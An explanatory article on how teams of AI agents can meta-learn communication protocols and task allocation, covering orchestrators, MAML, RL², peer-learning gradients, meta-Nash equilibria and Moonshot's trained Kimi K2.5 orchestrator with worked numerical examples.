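# Meta-learning of communication and task allocation in teams of AI agents

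## What it means for agents to learn how to coordinate

Meta-learning of communication and task allocation is AI research on how teams of agents can get better, over many tasks, at sharing information and dividing work. An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts towards a goal. In recent systems it is usually a language model that can call tools such as a file editor, a test runner or a search engine. The research draws on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several programs together by trial and error, and on the newer practice of building teams from language models. Papers in both areas apply terms like "meta-learning" and "self-evolution" loosely to systems that differ in what changes and whether anything changes after release.

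### A team that repairs software

*BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a team of agents jobs such as fixing a reported bug in a large open-source program. An orchestrator agent splits the task among subagents and combines their results. One subagent finds the faulty code, another edits it, and a third validates the change. This split keeps irrelevant material away from each agent. For example, the editing agent needs the location of the line to change, but not the record of how it was found.

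Someone or something has to coordinate these four programs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides that work into five decisions: when to create an agent, which agent to give work to, how agents should communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. Handling a single bug may require all five.

The orchestrator must first decide whether it needs a locator, since for a typo in a named file it would be quicker to open the file itself. Then it has to assign the pieces, and a careless split wastes time later. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that turns mathematical physics into machine-checkable proofs. Its orchestrator launches three to five subagents at once and gives each its own set of files, because two agents editing the same file produce conflicts that are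 hard to untangle. The orchestrator arrived at this pattern without the designers prescribing it. Task allocation consists of choices like these about which agent does which part of the work, in what order, and how many agents to use.

Agents must also learn what to say to each other. A locator cannot start without a summary of the bug, so Xu and colleagues add a preparatory step that rewrites each subagent's description into an exact statement of the inputs it needs and the outputs it returns. That statement is part of a message protocol, the rules or learned habits that fix who tells what to whom, when and in what form. Small omissions in a protocol can make a task fail even when each agent acts reasonably from its own point of view. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to work out which book on a list its owner had read most slowly, in words per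 day. For the lesser-known titles, the searching agent found only estimated word counts and passed them on without marking them as estimates. The planning agent took every figure as exact and named the wrong book.

Combining results is a separate problem, because two edits that each work alone may fail together. The orchestrator in the tensor-network project merges the returned changes and builds the merged code before accepting them. The team then has to decide whether to submit or run another round of checks. None of the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026 used reinforcement learning to train this decision. The systems stopped after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check passed.

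Besides orchestrators, Zhang lists debates, in which several agents argue and a resolver decides, and swarms of nearly identical agents that work in parallel. In any of these arrangements, people can fix the decisions in advance, but it is easy to fix them badly. Hao and colleagues built a planner, a developer and a reviewer by hand and set them to repair Ansible, a program for automating computer administration. The team resolved 40.8% of the test issues, while a single agent on the same language model resolved 44.7%. The test had only 76 issues, so the difference is about three issues, too few to be conclusive alone, but their hand-designed teams trailed the single agent on six of nine test sets. These teams were also the baseline the paper set out to improve, and a more patient designer might have done better. Still, adding agents does not guarantee better results, which is the practical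 case for letting coordination improve with experience.

### What there is to change

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A language-model agent's policy depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on the text in the model's context when it acts.

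Reward is the score that training tries to raise. Xu and colleagues use a very plain one: 1 if the submitted repair passes all the tests, 0 if it does not, and 0 for every step along the way. Reinforcement learning runs the policy many times and adjusts it so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise as

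$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ over an attempt, where the factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. With the repair team's all-or-nothing reward and no such discount, $J$ is simply the probability that the team fixes the bug.

One can change a policy by training the model's weights or by changing its scaffold, meaning everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, including instructions, tools, memory and shared rules. Hao and colleagues describe a team as a pair $(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O})$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents, each a language model with its own scaffold, and $\mathcal{O}$ consists of the protocols between agents and the rules that all of them see. In their implementation, the role instructions and the notes that agents keep on one another are text files, so editing one can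 change what the team does on its next task without a training run.

### Learning within a task and across tasks

Suppose the repair team moves to a code repository it has never seen. On the first bug, the locator searches the wrong folders and the validator runs the wrong tests. By the fifth, the agents have learned where things are in the repository and which agents to tell about a failed test. This adaptation within one task, or a short run of related tasks, is the inner loop.

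The outer loop is slower. It changes how the inner loop adapts, and it evaluates each change over many repositories. It might favour a locator that maps the test folders before it reads any code, or a validator that sends the failing command to the editor along with the verdict. These habits contain no facts about any particular repository, but they help the team learn such facts sooner.

Beck and colleagues make the difference from ordinary training precise. A reinforcement-learning algorithm is a function $f$ that takes in the data from past attempts and returns a policy. In ordinary training people write $f$ and the computer finds the policy. In meta-reinforcement learning the computer also learns $f$, or parts of it, by adjusting parameters $\theta$ to maximise

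$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D} \mid \theta, \mathcal{M}}\left[\sum_{h=K}^{H} G(\tau_h)\right].$$

Read from the outside in, the formula draws a task $\mathcal{M}$, such as a repository, from a collection of tasks. The learner makes a series of attempts at the task, recorded in $\mathcal{D}$, while $f_\theta$ keeps updating the policy. The formula then adds up the returns $G(\tau_h)$ from attempt $K$ through the last attempt, $H$. Attempts before $K$ are practice and don't count toward the total. A team with a private copy of the repository can practice this way and try risky things, but when a team works on a live product, every attempt counts, so $K$ is zero.

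A policy trained for a long time on one repository could score very well by memorising where that repository's settings file is, and be of little use elsewhere. Training across many repositories rewards methods that find such a file quickly. Beck and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with a toy problem in which an agent must reach a hidden goal somewhere on a circle around it. After meta-training, the agent can learn to reach a new goal within a handful of attempts, while a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions.

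To achieve this gain, meta-learning needs far more data beforehand, and because it fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, the procedure may do worse on other kinds of tasks. It also has to be tested differently, because a high score on the training tasks would not show whether the system had learned to adapt or had only learned those tasks. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the usual test, in which the inner loop learns from some experience of a new task and is then scored on further experience that was held back.

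### Three kinds of system

"Meta-learning" and similar terms now refer to agents whose weights are trained for fast adaptation, orchestrators trained to organise each new task, and teams that edit their own scaffold or code between tasks.

**Fast-adapting agents** fit the formula above most closely. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a clear single-agent example, using a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning sets the network's weights. In the inner loop, only the internal state changes, so the agent can keep learning about a new problem with its weights frozen. In a team, each agent also has to adapt to the other members. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, include unfamiliar partners and altered roles among the changes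 that a trained policy may meet in use. They want evaluations to state how much adaptation they allow, since working with a new partner immediately is different from doing so after retraining.

**Trained orchestrators** learn to run a team. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes an "agent swarm" in which reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, while its subagents keep fixed weights. Such an orchestrator composes a new team for every task, but it does not necessarily learn from one task to the next. If it would split its hundredth job exactly as it would have split its first, it did its learning during training. This is meta-learning only in the loose sense that practice on many tasks has taught the orchestrator how to approach the next one.

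**Self-revising teams** use their record of past tasks to rewrite parts of themselves. Hao and colleagues write this step as $\mathcal{M}_{k+1} = \Omega(\mathcal{M}_k, \mathcal{E}_{1:k})$, where $\mathcal{M}_k$ is now the team after $k-1$ revisions, $\mathcal{E}_{1:k}$ is its experience so far and $\Omega$ is the procedure that turns experience into changes. After the mistake over the books, their system Meta-Team added a shared rule that any looked-up figure must include its source and a level of confidence. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for calling a system "self-evolving". The system's own experience must drive the change, the change must last and alter later behaviour, and the system must start some of its exploration or learning itself. They add that full autonomy is still a goal, and they include weaker cases in their survey.

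Whether a self-revising team learns how to learn depends on $\Omega$. In Meta-Team, people wrote the questions that guide each review, so the team improves at its tasks by a largely fixed method. If the team also revised how it conducts those reviews, and kept the revisions that led to faster progress, it would come much closer to the strict definition.

Of these systems, only the self-revising team makes lasting changes to itself after deployment. A fast-adapting agent with frozen weights changes its behaviour during a task, but it starts the next task from the same point once its internal state is cleared. A trained orchestrator stays the same until its developer retrains it. An inspection before release therefore remains informative about the orchestrator's weights until then, whereas a self-revising team may differ from the inspected version after a single job. The team's operator can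 also switch revision off, as Hao and colleagues did for their final tests. Their teams revised themselves on about 20 tasks per test set, then worked with everything frozen on held-out tasks, which had not been used for revision. The published scores therefore measure the results of earlier revision, not how a team behaves if it keeps revising itself in use.

### A short history

For decades, people designed the protocols that agents used to coordinate. In the contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards the work. The idea of learning to learn developed separately. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, credits the scheme of two nested loops to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987 and by Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt in 1998. From 2016,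 small neural networks began to learn their own messages. In CommNet, for example, agents exchanged lists of numbers and learned through training how to use them. By Beck and colleagues' count, most research on meta-reinforcement learning also dates from after 2016. The multi-agent systems of this period typically had a fixed number of agents and a narrow communication channel between them.

Language-model teams, which appeared from about 2023, communicated in ordinary sentences and could vary in size, but at first people again designed their protocols. MetaGPT, an early team for writing software, had five roles in a fixed order. As *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes it, each role watched a shared message board for particular kinds of message, and nobody could revise the division of work once execution had begun. *Long Live the Librarian!*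 (2026) contrasts such pipelines with later designs in which an orchestrator picks the next subagent during the job. Teams then began to learn the orchestration itself. Xu and colleagues searched automatically for useful subagents in December 2025, and the Kimi report followed in February 2026 and Meta-Team in May. By October 2026 there was a small literature on self-revising teams. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) builds on Meta-Team's public code, and *EvoTeam* (2026) keeps rules for handing over work in separate families so that lessons from one sort of task do not overwrite those from another.

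## Choosing what may change and training agents to adapt

A team of agents can improve only in the parts that its designer leaves open to change. The choice affects what an improvement costs, how easily someone can take it back and whether a person can see what happened. The notation of Hao and colleagues, who write a team as agents plus orchestration, $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O})$, makes it easy to list the options. They split the orchestration further:

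$$\mathcal{O} = (\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{S}).$$

The protocol $\mathcal{P}$ specifies when and how agents exchange information and hand over intermediate results. The shared scaffold $\mathcal{S}$ contains the roster, the team's organisation and the rules that every agent sees. Each agent $a_i$ also has its own scaffold $s_i$. Each finished task produces an experience $e = (x, \tau, r)$, consisting of the task, the trace and the outcome. The update procedure $\Omega$ uses these experiences to turn the current team into the next one.

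### Parts of a team that can change

A designer can therefore allow changes to the model's weights $\theta$, an agent's individual scaffold, the protocol, the shared scaffold or $\Omega$ itself. These changes differ in the resources they require and in how easy they are to reverse and inspect, mainly because of where each part sits and how many agents depend on it.

| Open to change | Cost of one change | Undoing it | Inspecting it |
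|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights $\theta$ | High: a training run over many scored tasks | Reload the old weights | Very hard to read, so it takes behavioural tests |
| One agent's scaffold $s_i$ | Low: a text edit and some test tasks | Restore the old text | Easy to read, though the effect still needs testing |
| Protocol $\mathcal{P}$ | Low to moderate: sender and receiver must change together | Restore both sides at once | Easy if it is text, and traces show whether agents follow it |
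| Roster and shared rules $\mathcal{S}$ | Moderate: the whole team needs retesting | Restore the old version and any notes that depend on it | Easy to read, but effects spread through the team |
| Update procedure $\Omega$ | High: it takes several rounds of revision to judge | Restore $\Omega$ and every part it has altered | Readable if it is text, but its effects appear late |

Text edits look best on all counts, but an operator who reads an edit may still not know its effect. For example, if the validator in a software-repair team is told to report every failed test, it may overwhelm the editing agent with failures unrelated to the bug. The operator finds this out only by running the team again.

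Protocol edits involve at least two agents. If the locator starts giving line numbers in a new format while the editor still expects the old one, the handover fails even though each agent follows its own instructions. The table also treats the protocol as text, but in networks like CommNet, whose messages are lists of numbers, the protocol is in the weights and is as hard to read as they are.

Allowing the update procedure $\Omega$ to change carries a risk that the other options lack. A bad procedure can make several harmful edits before anyone notices, and restoring the old procedure does not undo them. An operator who allows such changes therefore needs saved copies of the whole team. Restoring a copy still does not remove code that the team has already merged into a live product.

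A designer can also open something much smaller than a scaffold. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration*, change only how many extra attempts each agent gets at its part of a reasoning problem. A search over sample tasks finds a weight $w_i$ for each agent, and a small network learns to predict these weights for a new type of task from features such as the average length of its questions. The agents then divide $B$ extra attempts by the rule

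$$m_i = B\,\frac{e^{\kappa(1-w_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa(1-w_j)}},$$

rounded to whole numbers, where a larger $\kappa$ favours low-weight agents more strongly. With ten extra attempts, $\kappa = 2$ and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agents get 2, 3 and 5 attempts. The models and their instructions stay the same, and an operator who distrusts the predictor can go back to an equal split. The rule does treat a low weight as the mark of a weak agent. By the paper's own account the weight reflects how much an agent contributes to accuracy, so a competent agent whose step hardly matters would also get a low weight, and extra attempts there would achieve little.

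Which parts of a team should be allowed to change depends on how its work will differ from its training. Hu and colleagues ask designers to state what changes, when it changes, what adaptation they allow and what counts as success. If only the repositories are new, a repair team may need only a memory of where things are. Hu and colleagues note that methods that train a fixed set of agents on pooled information often struggle when the set changes, so weights trained for exactly three agents could perform poorly if a fourth also joins halfway through a job.

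### Training through an adaptation step

If the weights are allowed to change, a designer can train them so that the agent later adapts quickly. One way is to score the agent after it has adapted. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a method based on this idea.

The procedure draws a batch of tasks. On each task $i$, an agent with starting weights $\theta$ makes a few attempts and takes one gradient step, a small change of the weights in the direction that raises its score fastest:

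$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta).$$

Here $J_i$ is the expected score on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The agent then makes fresh attempts with the adapted weights $\theta_i'$. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights to raise the scores of these fresh attempts, summed over tasks:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i J_i\big(\theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta)\big).$$

(Finn and colleagues write this with errors to minimise, which flips the signs.) Ordinary training on the same mixture of tasks looks for weights that score well on average without further training. MAML's starting weights may score poorly on every task, as long as a single step from them improves the scores a lot.

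To improve the starting weights, the outer loop has to work out how they affect the step as well as the score. For a model with a single weight, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} J_i(\theta') = J_i'(\theta')\,\big(1 + \alpha J_i''(\theta)\big).$$

The second derivative $J_i''$ describes how the step changes when the starting point moves. In a real network it becomes a large matrix, the Hessian, and accounting for it takes an extra pass through the network. First-order MAML drops this factor and treats the step as fixed. This is simpler and needs less computation, but it ignores part of how the starting point affects performance after the step, which matters when several agents learn together.

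When MAML is used with policy-gradient reinforcement learning, every adaptation step requires new attempts at the task, because policy-gradient methods learn from the current policy's own behaviour. MAML also relies on good weights for the different tasks lying close enough together for one starting point to reach them all. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) calls this a rather strong assumption for networks with very many weights. It also cites evidence that a network's early layers hardly change during adaptation. Much of MAML's benefit may therefore come from features that suit all the tasks from the start, and less from learning during adaptation.

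### Adapting through memory

An agent can also adapt through its memory, with its weights fixed during a task. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to do this. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a signal for whether the attempt has ended. Its internal state carries over between attempts at the same task and resets only when the task changes.

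The outer loop trains the weights to maximise the total reward over all attempts at a task. This makes exploration worthwhile without anyone programming it, because an agent that spends its first attempt mapping a maze loses a little reward on that attempt but gains more on later ones. The weights come to contain a learning procedure, and the internal state holds what that procedure has learned about the current task.

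Duan and colleagues compared the result with learning rules that people had designed. In one test the agent repeatedly chose among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With five machines and ten pulls, it collected an average of 6.7, against 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical rule with optimality guarantees for a closely related problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, at 438.9 against 463.7. The same network design matched the index when trained to imitate that rule's choices, so the shortfall came from the outer loop, where a good long-run strategy was hard to find through trial and error alone.

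*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) isolates what memory contributes. In one test, agents had to reach a door in a layout that stayed the same over nine attempts. Agents with a working memory raised their success rate from about 0.15 on the first attempt to above 0.8 on the ninth, while agents without it stayed near their first-attempt rate.

Neither way of adapting is better on every task. In their survey, Hoppmann and Scholz compare published results on a simulated running robot that has to match a target speed. MAML averaged a reward of about −150, while several memory methods reached about −25 from the first episode. On tasks outside the training range, MAML got no better than −400, against about −150 for RL². On a set of robot-arm tasks, however, MAML succeeded almost every time, while RL² improved slightly and then barely at all. Hoppmann and Scholz read many of these figures off graphs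 in other papers, and they say they cannot determine from the graphs why RL² copes so well with unfamiliar tasks.

Memory is the more natural fit for teams of language models, because these models already adapt to what is in their context. Keeping notes for the next attempt is also far simpler than computing how a gradient step would depend on billions of starting weights.

### When the partners learn too

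Both methods so far treat the task as fixed while the agent learns. In a team, the other agents learn too, so their behaviour keeps changing, and each agent influences how the others change. If a validator reports failures tersely, the editor may learn to guess at their causes. A validator that anticipated this would write fuller reports from the start.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put this influence into the gradient. Take agents A and B with starting parameters $\theta_0^A$ and $\theta_0^B$. They interact in an episode $\tau_0$, both update their parameters, and they interact again in an episode $\tau_1$. A's aim is a high return $G^A$ in the second episode. For one update, the theorem of Kim and colleagues gives A's gradient as

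$$\mathbb{E}\Big[G^A(\tau_1)\Big(\underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(\tau_0 \mid \theta_0^A)}_{\text{current policy}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(\tau_1 \mid \theta_1^A)}_{\text{own learning}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(\tau_1 \mid \theta_1^B)}_{\text{peer learning}}\Big)\Big],$$

where every $\nabla$ is taken with respect to A's starting parameters. The current-policy term covers what A does before anyone updates. The own-learning term follows the effect of A's start on A's later behaviour, much as MAML does. The peer-learning term follows its effect on B's later behaviour, by way of the experience that B learns from. An earlier method by Al-Shedivat and colleagues left this term out, which amounts to assuming that B would learn the same things whatever A did.

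### Two agents and two jobs

A small example shows how these terms work. Agents A and B each pick job 1 or job 2 without talking to each other, and both score 1 if they pick different jobs. If A picks job 1 with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, their expected score is

$$J(p,q) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

A's ordinary gradient is $1-2q$ and B's is $1-2p$. When $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the score is 0.5. A's gradient is 0 because B picks at random, so changing $p$ can't improve the score. B's gradient is −0.2 because A is more likely to pick job 1, so the score would rise if B picked it less often.

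Now each agent takes one step of size 0.5. A stays at $p' = 0.6$, B moves to $q' = 0.4$, and the score rises to 0.52. To find out how A's starting point affects this new score, differentiate through both updates:

$$\frac{dJ(p',q')}{dp} = (1-2q')\frac{dp'}{dp} + (1-2p')\frac{dq'}{dp} = 0.2 \times 1 + (-0.2)\times(-1) = 0.4.$$

Half of the gradient comes from A's own position after the update, and the other half comes from A's effect on B's update. (The current-policy term averages to zero here, because both agents use exact gradients and their updates do not depend on which jobs they drew.) The ordinary gradient for A was zero, because A's choice did not affect the score before learning. The new gradient moves A further towards job 1, which gives B something to learn from. If A starts at $p = 0.7$ instead, the score before any learning is still 0.5, but after one step it is 0.58.

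At $p = q = 0.5$, both agents' ordinary gradients are 0, so neither agent moves, and the gradient through the update is also 0. The agents could do better by moving apart, for instance to 0.6 and 0.4, but neither gradient indicates which agent should take which job. Something has to break the tie, such as a random start, noise from sampled episodes or a rule that the agent listed first takes job 1.

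In the two-job game, both parts of A's gradient point the same way, so an agent that ignored its effect on B would still move in the right direction, only more slowly. Kim and colleagues give a competitive game in which ignoring that effect moves the agent in the wrong direction. Agent A holds a number $x$ and scores $xy$, while agent B holds $y$ and scores $-xy$. Suppose both numbers start at 1 and each agent takes one gradient step of size 0.5, so that $x$ becomes 1.5 and $y$ becomes 0.5. A's own part of the gradient is then 0.5, but its effect on B, the peer term, contributes −0.75, so the total is −0.25. If A leaves out the peer term, it raises its starting $x$, and its score after adaptation falls. When Kim and colleagues trained an agent without the peer term, it got worse as meta-training went on, whereas an agent trained with the term settled on a winning strategy.

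Their larger experiments follow the same pattern. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate, their agent's total reward over a series of updates was 13.77 with the peer term and 6.13 without it. When the partners came from a population unlike the one in training, the totals were 11.12 with the term and 7.60 without it. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent learned to lose slightly at first and then exploit its opponent's reaction.

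In the cooperative experiment, which matters most for teams, the peer term hardly helped. Two agents controlled the front and back legs of a simulated cheetah, and one of them had previously learned to run the wrong way. Versions with and without the peer term performed about equally, and both did better than methods that ignored the agent's own future learning. Kim and colleagues explain that a joint reward already leads the partner to change in ways that benefit the other agent. One test with two agents does not rule out larger benefits elsewhere, for example where partners start close to a tie. Still, it gives little reason to include the peer term in a team that shares one score, especially since computing it requires the partners' parameters during meta-training. Kim and colleagues also tried estimating those parameters from the partner's actions, which worked less well.

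Agents can learn to account for their partners' learning without such a formula. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents with memory on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple opponent with randomly chosen habits, and had to work out from the moves which kind it was facing. These agents came to cooperate, but they ended up defecting when the researchers removed the simple opponents or told the agents whom they were playing.

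To find out why, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The slower training of the weights could thus teach an agent to influence its opponent's fast adaptation within a game, which is also the purpose of the peer term in Kim and colleagues' formula. These players were self-interested, and agents with one shared score have no reason to extort each other. But teams that let in outside agents risk extortion, since whatever makes an agent quick to adapt to a partner also lets the partner steer it.

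### An equilibrium of starting points

When every agent in a team trains its starting point for fast adaptation, it is not obvious what makes a set of starting points good. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026) adapts the Nash equilibrium from game theory, in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In a meta-Nash equilibrium, no agent can get a better score after adaptation by changing its own starting point while the others keep theirs.

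Formally, let $\mathbb{U}_m(\theta)$ be the agents' policies after they have adapted to task $m$ from the joint starting point $\theta$. Agent $i$'s expected return after adaptation is

$$\Psi_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[J_{i,m}(\mathbb{U}_m(\theta))\big].$$

A joint starting point $\theta^\star$ is a meta-Nash equilibrium if each agent's part of it is a best reply to the rest, that is, if

$$\theta_i^\star \in \arg\max_{u}\, \Psi_i(u, \theta_{-i}^\star) \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

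where $\theta_{-i}^\star$ stands for the other agents' starting points.

Gradient training does not look for equilibria directly. At best it finds stationary points, where no agent sees an upward slope in any direction open to it. Yan and colleagues prove that stationary points and meta-Nash equilibria coincide under two assumptions. One is regularity: each agent chooses its parameters from a bounded, closed and convex set, and $\Psi_i$ varies smoothly. The other, meta-gradient domination, requires a constant $C_i$ such that

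$$\max_{u}\, \Psi_i(u, \theta_{-i}) \;\leq\; \Psi_i(\theta) + C_i\, D_i(\theta), \qquad D_i(\theta) = \max_{v}\, \nabla_{\theta_i}\Psi_i(\theta) \cdot (v - \theta_i).$$

The left side is the best result that agent $i$ could reach by changing its own starting point, and $D_i$ is the largest gain predicted from the slope at its current position.

This means that if an agent could gain by moving anywhere, however far, there must be an upward slope at its current position. This gives a short proof. At an equilibrium, no small move towards any alternative can help, so there is no upward slope. At a stationary point, $D_i$ is zero, so no move of any size can help.

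That second step depends entirely on the domination assumption, which the two-job game violates. At $p = q = 0.5$ every slope is zero, but if A alone changed its starting point to $p = 1$, B's update would move B to $q = 0$, and the score after adaptation would be 1 instead of 0.5. The tied position is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because no change by A helps while B keeps picking at random, but it is not a meta-Nash equilibrium, because B learns. Gradient training could still stop there, and the theorem does not rule this out, because its assumption fails in the kind of game where agents must divide work between them.

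Yan and colleagues base their algorithm on potential games, in which a single function $\Phi$ captures every agent's incentives. When one agent alone changes its policy, $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as that agent's return. All agents can then be trained to increase $\Phi$, so training resembles MAML for a single agent. They prove that the game over starting points is also a potential game if each agent adapts independently of the others' policies. The update they test does not meet this condition, because each agent's gradient depends on what the others do. This is not a problem for a team with one shared score, because its members all have the same return after adaptation, but the agents in the experiments have different rewards.

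Their algorithm also uses the first-order shortcut. In the two-job game, this would cut A's gradient from 0.4 to 0.2 by removing A's effect on B's update. So the algorithm largely leaves out how agents shape one another's learning, even though the definition of a meta-Nash equilibrium includes it.

The experiments simulate a car merging from a ramp into a lane with eight other vehicles. Tasks differ in how strongly each of the eight tends to keep its speed, and all nine vehicles share one policy network. In three test tasks, the meta-trained policy matched a policy trained for that task after about ten gradient steps. Yan and colleagues then tried 5,000 starting situations across 50 random tasks. The meta-trained policy caused no collisions, while a policy pretrained on a different task and then adapted caused six. With the meta-trained policy, the merging car also drove slightly faster on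 average (12.2 metres per second against 11.5) and kept a larger minimum distance. Its ride was rougher, with a mean jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 0.64 against 0.12. The reward penalised strong acceleration but not jerk. The 0.64 figure warrants some caution because the results table lists the same value, 0.6424, as the other policy's acceleration.

In this comparison, the meta-trained policy beat a policy pretrained on a single wrong task, but it had also seen far more varied traffic, so the adaptation step may not explain its advantage. Training an ordinary policy on the same mixture of tasks would have separated the two explanations.

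## Training agents to divide and assign work

In the two-job game, the agents could get stuck because neither had any basis for choosing one job over the other. The contract net, Reid Smith's bidding scheme from 1980, gives agents a way to decide who does which job. An agent with work to hand out acts as manager and announces the task, specifying who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Free agents compare the announcements they have received and bid for the task that suits them best. The winner may split the task further and act as manager for the parts.

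Suppose a software-repair team has two locator agents, and the orchestrator asks for bids to find the code behind a bug. One locator reports that it has already mapped the relevant folders, while the other would have to start from nothing. A simple rule gives the work to the first, and anyone who reads the exchange later can see why. But a programmer still has to write the rules that the orchestrator uses to split the job and rank the bids, and the rules that the agents use to estimate their own suitability. If one locator habitually overrates itself, it will keep winning work until somebody changes the rules.

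An orchestrator trained on results can learn from experience how to divide and assign work, including how many pieces to make and which agents produce good results. It needs thousands of scored practice tasks, whereas a contract net, in which agents bid for tasks, works without training. Its choices are also harder to explain because they depend on learned weights instead of explicit bids. It may make poor use of an agent that joins after training because it hasn't learned what that agent can do.

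### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Zhang considers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. The orchestrator is a language model with the usual tools for searching, browsing and running code, plus two for delegation. One creates a subagent from a name and role instructions, and the other assigns a task to a named subagent. The orchestrator writes these calls as text, just as it would write a web search, so reinforcement learning can make it more or less likely to create a subagent. The orchestrator can launch several subagents at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes.

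In one published run, a user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video-game footage in 32 files. The orchestrator created 32 subagents, one per file, and told each to save its timeline to a separate file. It read the results, created nine more subagents to cut short clips, and then built the page. The trace shows the orchestrator following an instruction file that called for parallel subagents on any video over 25 megabytes, so at least part of this division of labour came from a hand-written rule.

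The subagents run on earlier, frozen versions of the model, and training treats their replies as observations, like the contents of a web page. Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing them. First, rewarding every agent for the final answer would reinforce some mistakes when the answer was correct and discourage some good work when it was wrong. Second, training all the agents together was likely to be unstable. Freezing the subagents keeps their abilities constant while the orchestrator learns to manage them, but it also prevents them from learning to work better with it. To save computation, Moonshot started with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

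The reward for a solution $y$ to task $x$ has three parts:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that they complete. The last term scores the solution. The weights on the first two terms, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, fall to zero during training.

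The bonuses help early in training but must later be removed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose solving a task earns a reward of 1 and using a team adds a total bonus of 0.3. Early in training, the orchestrator splits work badly, so its teams solve 40% of tasks while a lone agent solves 60%. The bonus raises the team's average reward to 0.7, above the lone agent's 0.6, so the orchestrator keeps practising. Later, its teams solve 80% of broad searches and would outperform a lone agent without the bonus. On simple lookups, however, a team might still solve only 70% while a lone agent solves 90%. With the bonus, the team would earn 1.0 against 0.9, and training would favour the worse method. Reducing the bonus weights to zero prevents this because the reward then depends only on the quality of the solution.

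Moonshot also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls, such as searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. The prompts did not ask the model to work in parallel.

### Counting the longest path

A limit on the total number of steps would give an orchestrator no reason to work in parallel, because ten steps cost the same whether one agent takes them or five agents share them. Kimi Team limits critical steps instead, a measure based on the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence. It divides a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, either by using a tool or by launching a group of subagents, and the stage ends when the slowest subagent in the group finishes:

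$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$.

Suppose the orchestrator spends one step launching three subagents, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps. The team takes 21 steps in all, but the longest path is only $1 + 10 = 11$. If the orchestrator splits the 10-step job into two parallel 5-step jobs, the team still takes 21 steps, but the longest path falls to $1 + 6 = 7$. Splitting the 5-step jobs further would not shorten this path, because the 6-step job is now the longest. Adding idle subagents would also leave the longest path at 7.

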